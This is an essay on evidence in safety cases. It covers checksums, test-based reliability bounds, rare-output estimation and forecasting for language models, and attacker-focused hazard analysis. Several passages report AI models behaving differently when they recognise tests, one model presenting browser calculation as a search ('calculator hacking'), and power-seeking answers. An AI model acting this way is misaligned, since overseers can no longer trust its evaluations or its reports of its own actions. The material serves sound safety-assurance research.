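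This calculation uses the fair coin again. Real damage can be easier to detect than that if it flips only a few bits, but it can also be harder. Under some checksum rules, the correct checksum for a message of all zeros is zero, so a line stuck at zero delivers a valid message every time. *Cyclic Redundancy Checks and Error Detection* (2022) points out that errors in real networks also include inserted and deleted bits, which are harder for the usual checksums to detect because everything after the error shifts.

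Damage may also happen where the checksum doesn't apply. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a fault at Twitter in which corrupt data reached a cache, apparently after a network switch had damaged it. Switches recalculate the Ethernet checksum before they pass a message on, so if the damage occurs inside the switch, the new checksum can match the corrupt data. Engineers later found that an operating system bug had also contributed.

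One answer is to check files from end to end. Globus, a service that transfers large scientific files, computes a checksum when it reads a file at the source. It then writes the file to storage at the destination, reads it back and computes the checksum again. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) explains that network checksums cover only transmission, but reading and writing can also damage files.

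None of this helps against an attacker, who can compute a valid checksum in one step. Protecting against attackers requires something like a message authentication code, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key, using a cipher, and attaches to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects the message if the results differ. Dworkin (2005) says in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, published by the US standards institute NIST, that checksums are designed to detect only accidental changes, while authentication codes are designed to detect intentional ones too. However, NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* defines the code as a "cryptographic checksum", so a reviewer who sees "checksum" in a safety case should find out whether it uses a secret key.

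A 32-bit checksum and a 32-bit authentication code have the same chance of missing random damage, 2^-32, so accident data would hardly distinguish them. An attacker without the key has to guess the code, but can guess repeatedly. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every possible code for one message takes about 50 days with 32 bits and more than 500 million years with 64. Dworkin considers 64 bits sufficient for most applications and recommends limiting the number of failed attempts for each key. If a system allows 1,024 failed attempts and its users accept a one-in-a-million risk of a forgery, 30 bits are enough.

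Such a limit can conflict with safety engineering. A crane in a noisy yard that receives one damaged message a second would reach a limit of 1,024 failures in 17 minutes, even without an attacker. It would then need a new key or have to stop working. A longer code makes a strict limit unnecessary.

Unlike a good checksum, an authentication code is not guaranteed to detect a few flipped bits, so a designer may want both. It also does not prevent replay. Someone can record a genuine "lift" command and transmit it again an hour later, and the code will still be correct. Dworkin suggests adding a message number or a timestamp so that the receiver can recognize the copy.

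### What a reviewer should ask

An author who offers a design argument will usually present one very small number. The reviewer's job is to find the accidents to which the number doesn't apply. For the crane, these questions would be a good start:

1. What is the figure under the least favourable accident, as opposed to a random one? The author should consider stuck outputs, repetition and dropped bits, and explain why the design limits the damage from biases that nobody has measured.
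2. Where does a complete, valid command already exist? The crane's own remote makes them all day. A jammed button sends a perfect lift command with a perfect checksum, and so might a memory that repeats the last message after a power cut.
3. How many attempts does an accident get? Besides the number of damaged messages and cranes, the answer depends on whether the receiver locks, resets or simply waits for the next message.
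4. What can cause the harm without passing the check? A short circuit at the hoist motor needs no radio message. If it happens once in 20,000 crane-years, it uses up half of the crane's accident budget, and a better checksum won't recover any of it.
5. Which later change would spoil the argument? A software update that stores commands in batches, or a test tool that keeps a copy of a valid one, can introduce dependence while the checksum stays the same. The safety case should list such changes among the claim's lapse conditions.
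6. What does someone need in order to produce the pattern on purpose? If the answer is a published manual and a cheap radio, the design may still be excellent evidence, but only for the accident half.

The second question deserves the most time, because a fault that releases a real command is usually much more likely than noise that imitates one. An author can calculate the chance of imitation to many decimal places, but that calculation leaves out the fault.

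## Estimating the accident rate from tests and operating records

Most systems have no unique signal or checksum that rules out accidents by design. Their safety cases have to rely on experience instead, either many test runs or years of operating records in which the harm never happened. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many chances the harm had to happen.

### The rule of three

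Suppose the harm has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of getting through all n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean run unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about one in 100.

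The bound of 3/n means that if the probability were any higher, a run this long without a failure would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the probability is below 3/n. Nor is it a best guess, since the true probability may be far lower or even zero. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. To support a rate below one in a billion per hour, they need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand identical units running side by side would take about 342 years.

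The claim for the crane is much less demanding, at one unexplained start in 10,000 crane-years, but supporting it by counting would still take 30,000 crane-years without an unexplained start, or 750 years for forty cranes. After 25 years without one, the terminal's records would support a rate of about one start in 333 crane-years.

### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

Figures like one in a billion per hour come from real requirements, such as the limit on catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite this limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and don't consider it excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

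In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, concluded that there was no practical way to test software to this level. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, starts with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit that just met the target would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 units on test, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

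A possible shortcut is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to such figures predicts that the program will meet the target after 23 repairs. But the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

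Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Testers can measure each version's failure rate, but they can't confirm that the failures are independent. Suppose two versions fail together once in ten million hours, some 300 times more often than independence would predict. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and the engineers might take that result as proof of independence. When Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than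 others, so versions written by different people tend to fail on the same ones.

Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time before a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, but a flight control computer that handles ten inputs a second does not. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level but also notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

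### Adding prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. If the assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only one chance in a thousand of running another million. An assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

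Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers the question of where such a belief should come from. The assessor commits only to a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits these beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure.

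For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program contains no fault that could cause the harm, and has no other belief about the program's failure rate. In the worst case, the remaining 10% falls on a failure rate high enough to matter in future use but low enough that the tests would probably have missed it. After n clean trials, the chance of another n clean trials is then at least 97%, compared with 50% for the assessor who knew nothing. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the chance is still at least 83%.

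The method helps much less when future use is far longer than the test. Over the next 100n trials, the assessor who started with 90% confidence can count on only a 90.5% chance of no failure, barely more than the 90% that the initial belief alone guaranteed. Almost all of the assurance comes from whatever justified that belief, such as a design argument.

### Ten million uses a day

AI models are easier to test in bulk because many copies can answer test questions at once, but deployment also runs many copies at once. If a model produces no harmful output in 100,000 tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the chance of a harmful output per use. At 10 million uses a day, that still allows up to 300 harmful outputs a day.

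| Tests with no harmful output | 95% upper bound per use | Harmful outputs still possible at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 11 billion | 1 in 3.65 billion | 1 a year |

Whether 300 a day is acceptable depends on the harm. It might be fine for rude replies, but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. For severe harms, developers would need to estimate the probability of outputs they have never seen, and researchers have tried two main ways to do this.

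### Searching for the rare output and correcting for the search

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on very small language models of one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

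The more successful approach was importance sampling. Suppose a model produces the harmful output only if three particular words appear in three particular places, and each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being there. The true probability is one in a billion. A tester changes the distribution so that each word appears half the time, and now one input in eight triggers the output. Each word is 500 times more common in the test than in real use, so the tester counts each hit as (1/500)^3, or 8 in a billion, instead of as 1. One eighth of 8 in a billion is one in a billion, the true probability, and a few dozen samples are enough to get close to it.

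The hard part is finding the three words. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which indicate how much changing each input token would raise the score of the target token. One version of the method adjusted each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, which let it find combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models. If the search fails, the estimate is zero, no matter how common the output is.

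Another method doesn't need to find even one input that produces the target token. It records the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts, one that matters especially for the target token and one with everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be wrong. In these experiments it was less accurate than importance sampling, though both did better than ordinary sampling.

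Wu and Hilton give a case in which the ranking would be reversed. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but one could still estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. A failed search for such an input therefore doesn't show that the output is improbable.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same small models. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overestimate.

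Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. If one in ten activations passes at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. This method was less biased than recombination, but it sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, especially for hexadecimal strings. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombination scored better. A safety case should probably use that kind of scoring, because an underestimate could get a dangerous system approved.

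All of this work concerns single tokens from tiny models. Other research from 2026 takes different approaches. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) replaces sampling with calculation, but only for simple, untrained networks with random weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics. Neither gives safety case writers a tested way to estimate how likely a large model is to carry out a harmful plan over several hours.

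### Extrapolating from the worst test questions

A team led by researchers at Anthropic started with something that developers can measure on large models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. A question that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer once in a million tries. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability, and they forecast how high it will be for the worst question in a large deployment. The method has four steps:

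1. Collect a test set, say 1,000 questions, from the same distribution as the questions that the model will meet in use.
2. Measure each question's elicitation probability p, by asking many times or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model.
3. Take the ten highest values, convert each to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such a question is.
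4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use.

The straight line means that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast for the worst in 10,000 is 10^−4.5. For the worst in 10 million it is 10^−1.9, or about one in 80. Even if the model never gave a harmful answer in testing, the forecast is that some user will ask a question that gets one fairly easily. Small errors in the slope matter, because if the exponent shrank by only a fifth at each step, the forecast for the worst in 10 million would be about one in 400.

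Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, with questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used another model to write 100,000 questions for each substance. To save computing, in most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of every possible harmful answer. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

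Across all the test sizes, forecasts of the worst question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole test set. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

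The researchers also forecast whether some instruction from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, though a model with real tools may act differently from how it answers a quiz.

The forecasting experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. A system tested on 1,000 questions and used 10 million times a day would exceed its test set by a factor of 10,000 in one day and more than three million in a year. The questions in the test set and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, and the simulated users never learned from a refusal. The forecasts therefore treat misuse as a random draw, which is reasonable when many people each ask once, but not when one person keeps rewording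 the question.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed for the second step. They make harmful answers more common by adding a vector to a model's internal activations, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change, as in importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

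Their experiments also show that testing a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models without using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Results like these make it hard to start a conservative Bayesian argument from the belief that a model has no chance of producing the harm.

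### When use differs from the tests

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. With language models, rewording a request can be enough to change the figure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully 5 times in a trillion when asked about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a version that asked about ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand, some 300 million times higher. Ordinary sampling could not have confirmed the lower figure, since 10,000 answers with no harmful ones only support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. A sample of that size could check the higher figure, which is the one that matters for safety.

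OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write it instead. They count the replies that show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compare the counts with what happens after release. Across several releases, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

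The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Without these differences, the largest error from changes in what users asked would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but it applies to ordinary chat traffic from one model to the next, not to a new product or a new group of users.

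The predictions for GPT-5.4 were also no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. They did better where behaviour changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

Replaying conversations is still subject to the rule of three. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 50 times a day.

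### Many copies of one model

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but 100,000 tests of an AI model may contain far fewer than 100,000 of them. Suppose the testers wrote 1,000 questions and collected 100 answers to each. If the harm depends entirely on the question, they have run only 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound is then 0.3%, which allows 30,000 harmful outputs a day instead of 300.

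Failures in use can also happen at the same time. Cranes wear out at different times, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so the same input can cause the same failure in all of them. An average of 300 harmful outputs a day might mean none for 99 days and 30,000 on the hundredth, after a popular website or a software update exposes every copy to the same trigger. The operator could not predict this from the previous three months of records, which would show no harmful outputs.

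A developer also can't multiply probabilities when one copy of a model checks another. If each copy misses one dangerous request in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both copies will miss one in a million. But two copies of the same model are likely to fail on the same requests, even more so than Knight and Leveson's programs, which had different authors. The joint rate could be close to one in a thousand.

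### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike a relay, an AI model may behave better because it is being tested. If a model misbehaves only in situations it classifies as real, the tests it recognises don't count as trials. If it recognises 99% of 100,000 tests, only 1,000 count, and the bound is again 30,000 harmful outputs a day.

OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. So replaying real conversations seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test, at least for this model. Replaying would not expose a model that misbehaves only after a rare signal, such as a date or a piece of news, that none of the old conversations contain.

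Wu and Hilton hoped that estimating rare outputs could eventually help with such a model. Testers would define a distribution of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in use, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour on it, even if no sample showed such behaviour. They add in a footnote that, to prevent false alarms, the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model could not trigger it "by accident". The proposal therefore assumes the accident half of an attack-only claim and can't be used to support it.

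### When "never seen" is evidence

A clean record supports the accident half of the claim when it meets four conditions:

- **Enough trials.** The number of independent trials is at least three divided by the claimed rate.
- **The same use.** The trials come from the kind of use that the claim covers, and from the current version of the system.
- **Working detection.** Somebody would have noticed the harm. Testers can check this by planting known examples. If they find only 80 out of 100, then 100,000 clean tests count as 80,000, and the bound at 10 million uses rises from 300 a day to 375.
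- **No special behaviour under test.** The system could not tell that it was being tested, or there is good reason to think that this makes no difference.

If the record falls short only in the number of trials, it is still worth reporting, but it shows little more than that too few cases have come up. Meeting these conditions doesn't help with the half of the safety case about adversarial effort, because people rarely search for the harm in ordinary use.

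The same records can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. If each of the terminal's 40 receivers gets one damaged message a second, together they get about 1.26 billion a year. Less than two and a half years of records in which no receiver accepted a damaged message would support an acceptance rate below one in a billion, provided that the damage is varied and the receivers log what they accept. The terminal would still need 750 years of records for unexplained starts of the hoist from all causes.

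A safety case for an AI model can replace "never seen" with the numbers behind it, such as "We replayed 100,000 separate conversations from last month with the new model and found no harmful output. At 10 million uses a day, this is compatible with up to 300 harmful outputs a day." If the safety case needs fewer than one a year, the reviewer can see that the tests fall short by a factor of about 100,000.

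## Repeating the hazard analysis with an attacker in place of chance

Engineers at refineries and other process plants can't wait thousands of years for accident records, so they usually calculate an accident rate instead. They multiply the frequency of a fault by the chance that each protection layer (a barrier such as an alarm or a relief valve) fails to keep the fault from causing harm. The same calculation can show how much easier the harm becomes when somebody causes the fault on purpose.

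### One vessel, two calculations

Suppose a vessel will burst if its pressure control fails and none of three protection layers works. The figures here are illustrative.

| | By accident | Attacker controls everything electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 0.1 times a year | Whenever the attacker chooses |
| Operator fails to act on the alarm | 0.1 | 1 |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 | 1 |
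| Mechanical relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the layers fail independently, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million a year. An attacker who controls everything electronic can raise the pressure, silence the alarm and block the shutdown. Only the relief valve is left, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. If we guess that there is one attempt per century, the rate of successful attacks is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 a year, which is 100 times the accident rate. The two rates would be equal only if attempts came once in 10,000 years.

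The accident column follows common practice. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, says in its podcast that under IEC 61511, analysts can't assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. That is about 11 years, which most companies round to ten. Marszal thinks the figure is very pessimistic for most control loops, but this pessimism adds no margin against an attack. If the pressure control actually failed once a century, the accident rate would fall to one in 10 million, while the attack rate would stay at one in 10,000.

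If the plant replaces the relief valve with a second electronic shutdown that also fails one time in 100, the calculated accident rate is still one in a million a year. But every attack now succeeds, so the rate of successful attacks rises 100-fold, to one in 100 a year.

The accident rate depends on the layers failing independently, and an intruder who can reach several of them also removes that independence. Bloomfield and colleagues list threats to the independence of safety barriers among the most significant effects of security on a safety case. Reaching several layers takes more work than reaching one. Marszal notes that an attack on the safety system alone generally achieves nothing, because the attacker also has to get into the control system to start the dangerous event. However, intruders did reach a plant's safety controller in 2017.

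The relief valve's 0.01 probability of failure also needs to be reassessed. Engineers size a valve for the overpressures they expect, but an attacker might open the feed, close the outlet and turn up the heat at the same time. If the vessel then produces more gas than the valve can release, the attack succeeds even though the valve opens as designed. On the other hand, repeated attempts may not help the attacker much. A valve that opened this morning will probably open again this afternoon, so 100 attempts in one day don't give the attacker 100 independent chances.

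### Which scenarios a hacker could cause

A refinery has thousands of combinations like this one, and most plants already have a list of them. In a process hazard analysis, a team works through the plant and asks what could go wrong in each part, such as too much pressure or too little flow. The team records the causes, the consequences and the safeguards. Marszal and McGlone, in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, reuse these records to look for attacks. For each scenario, the analyst goes through the following steps:

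1. Decide whether somebody could trigger the cause electronically. If not, go to the next scenario.
2. Decide the same for disabling each safeguard. If even one safeguard is out of a hacker's reach, go to the next scenario.
3. If a hacker could cause the whole scenario, look up how severe its consequence is.
4. Either set a security level to match the consequence or add a safeguard that no cyberattack can disable.

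The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) treats control loops, automatic safety functions and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, but treats mechanical devices such as relief valves as not hackable. Operators' responses are included because an intruder can change the pressure at which an alarm sounds, so operators may never learn that anything is wrong. Marszal's example of an unhackable cause is an operator adding two bags of a reactant instead of three.

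The security levels come from IEC 62443, which defines four. Marszal suggests that level 2 might be enough for a scenario that ends in a minor injury, while several deaths might call for level 3 or 4. The security team then chooses measures such as encryption or two-factor authentication to reach that level. If the level is too demanding, the plant can add a spring-loaded relief valve or a purely pneumatic shutdown, and ISA then no longer counts the scenario when setting the level. Unlike encryption, an added mechanical safeguard also lowers the accident rate. A 2017 ISA technical report includes a similar search for scenarios in which the cause and all the control barriers are hackable.

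The method takes little extra effort because the hazard team has already done most of the analysis. That analysis would also help an attacker, so the records need protection. Marszal describes a hazard study in the wrong hands as "basically an instruction manual for how to blow up your plant".

However, an analyst who follows these steps will skip the vessel in the table because nobody can hack its relief valve, even though the illustrative attack rate is 100 times the accident rate. That is sensible when deciding where to spend a cybersecurity budget, but it isn't enough for a safety case that claims a stated rate. I think the safety case should list every scenario in which only one mechanical safeguard would stop a hacker from causing the harm, along with the safeguard's failure probability and the conditions that would overwhelm it.

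The review also covers only remote attacks, though somebody inside the plant may be able to disable a relief valve that can't be reached remotely. It is limited to scenarios that the hazard team wrote down. Marszal says that the team has looked at basically every combination of random failures with a serious consequence, but a team that thinks in terms of chance has good reason to leave out combinations that are very unlikely to occur at random. Bloomfield and colleagues change the hazard study itself by adding security prompts to the list that the team works through and bringing in people from more disciplines.

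### Target sets at nuclear plants

Nuclear analysts put the neglected combinations back deliberately. A nuclear plant's risk assessment contains fault trees, diagrams that use AND and OR to show which combinations of failures lead to damage of the reactor core. Varnado and Whitehead (2008), in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees*, explain how to turn these into a map of possible sabotage. The analyst keeps the logic of the fault trees, throws away the probabilities and then does the following:

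1. Add events that the risk assessment left out as too improbable, such as a burst tank, a breached pipe or a cut cable.
2. Remove events that are beyond the attackers in the design basis threat, the official description of whom the plant must be able to resist.
3. Replace each remaining event with the areas of the plant from which somebody could cause it.
4. Solve the tree to find the target sets, the combinations of areas that an attacker would have to enter.
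5. Find the combinations of areas that would block every target set if the plant protected them, and choose one. The areas in it become the vital areas.

For a small invented example, suppose the core loses cooling if the plant loses off-site power and both of its diesel generators. Generator A is in room 1, generator B is in room 2, and the cables from both run through room 3. Somebody can disable generator A from room 1 or room 3, and generator B from room 2 or room 3, so the attacker needs:

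(room 1 OR room 3) AND (room 2 OR room 3)

This simplifies to room 3 OR (room 1 AND room 2). The target sets are room 3 alone, and rooms 1 and 2 together. The plant can block both by protecting room 3 and either of the other rooms. Off-site power doesn't appear in the formula because Varnado and Whitehead tell analysts to assume it is already lost. The power lines run for miles outside the fence, where the plant's guards can't protect them.

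If off-site power fails once in ten years and each generator fails to start one time in 100, all three fail together by accident once in 100,000 years, provided that the failures are independent. An accident that destroyed the cables in room 3 might also be too rare to include. For an attacker, however, room 3 is the shortest route because it requires entering only one room. Varnado and Whitehead also don't let analysts exclude a cable tray from the analysis on the grounds that an attacker wouldn't know which cables it holds.

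The International Atomic Energy Agency gives similar advice in *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024). It warns that one attack may trigger several events that safety analysts treat as independent. An explosion or a few coordinated acts could disable every copy of a safety system at once. Attackers can also combine small acts to produce a large effect. If somebody blocks the drains and then breaches a cooling pipe, the water may reach equipment that the safety analysis had shown to be safe from flooding.

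Dropping the probabilities forces analysts to make yes-or-no decisions about people. A risk assessment might give operators a 90% chance of restarting a pump in time. In the sabotage version, they either always succeed or never do. Varnado and Whitehead allow analysts to count on an operator's action only if:

- there is enough time for it, and people can get to the place
- the attackers can't interfere
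- the equipment is ready for use
- the plant has approved procedures and trains its staff on them in similar conditions

They are more lenient about timing, and don't require analysts to assume that a random breakdown or a maintenance outage happens during the attack. This is reasonable for breakdowns, but attackers can pick a week when generator B is taken apart for maintenance, and room 1 alone is then a target set. Varnado and Whitehead deal with outages separately, for example by having the plant protect a different area until the repair is finished. The IAEA tells analysts to cover all the states that a facility may be in, and notes that equipment could be unavailable during an attack by chance or because of maintenance.

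The method has a long record of use. American regulators originally expected plants to treat nearly all safety-related equipment as vital, then funded research into a more systematic approach. Analysts applied the resulting methods to every US nuclear plant in the late 1970s and early 1980s. This shows that the method is practical for very complicated systems, but it doesn't prove that the method finds every route an attacker could take.

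Its treatment of attackers is useful for any attack-only claim. The analyst first models everything that would cause a release, whether or not anyone could do it, and then removes what the assumed attackers can't do. If the assumptions about attackers change, the analyst repeats that step and the later ones but keeps the rest of the model. The author of the crane's safety case could do the same when the 30-day estimate expires.

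In *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, Cohn, Sandt and colleagues criticise the method for assuming that core damage is imminent once attackers have sabotaged a vital area, rather than analysing what happens next. The assumption is cautious, but it treats a plant where operators have ten minutes to respond the same as one where they have ten hours.

### Reading a finished safety case for malice

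Many systems have neither a list of hazard scenarios nor a fault tree, only a written argument. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University start from that argument. They demonstrate their method on the kind of paper coffee cup that fast-food restaurants use. They chose a product without software to make clear that the method covers every kind of malice, not only hacking.

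Their safety case assumes at the top that the cup contains no toxic material, so the rest of the case can concentrate on burns. Nobody would question this if accidents were the only concern, but a poisoner could make it false. The researchers mark this assumption, then work down through the case and mark every other claim and assumption that a malicious person could undermine.

The storage branch contains claims that moisture, pressure and toxic substances won't harm the stored cups, that the packages carry storage instructions, and that someone checks the storage every week. The original argument included a note that all of this relied on "humans doing the right thing". Malicious people by definition don't, so the researchers add claims about restricted access, protection from tampering and vetting of staff.

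Analysts compare the wording of the new security claims with that of the existing safety claims and rewrite them together, because a separate list would duplicate work and make conflicts between safety and security harder to see. In one example, the safety claims were about cups and a security claim was about packages of cups. In the final version, the packages are kept in a restricted, monitored area where neither accident nor malice can harm the cups. At least two people check the packages each week for damage and tampering, and the checkers' names go into a record that nobody can alter.

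The crane's safety case might claim that no two remotes share an identity code because installers follow a procedure for setting the switches. This claim also relies on people doing the right thing. An installer could copy a code on purpose, and a record that only the installer signs wouldn't reveal it.

Bandur and colleagues argue that protection against careless behaviour is not enough against malicious behaviour. A good lid keeps the coffee in when somebody knocks the cup over, but a malicious person could damage the lid in a way the customer doesn't notice. The lid would then fail in the accident it was designed for.

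They describe the method as less than a full security analysis, and they had not yet compared it with approaches that treat safety and security as equals from the start. A coffee cup is also an undemanding test. The method depends on how much the original author wrote down, because a reviewer can't mark an assumption that isn't in the safety case. It would work well as a first pass by a reviewer with an existing safety case and a few days, but poorly as the only evidence for how much effort an attack would take.

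### Random and targeted losses in networks

The way a system's parts connect can make it resistant to accidents but vulnerable to attacks. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a handful had a great many, as with airports linked by flights. They removed nodes and measured the diameter, which they defined as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

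Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random didn't change its diameter, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. Random removal nearly always hits a node that few paths use, while an attacker targets the hubs. In the network where all nodes were similar, the method of choosing nodes made no substantial difference because there were no hubs to target.

They also tried this on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Losing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the diameter, but losing the best-connected 2.5% (155 nodes) more than tripled it. A random draw of 155 nodes would pick exactly that set about once in 10^313 tries, but anyone with the map can find it by sorting the nodes by number of connections. The failure rate of routers at the time was only 0.33%, so years of ordinary operation would not have revealed the weakness.

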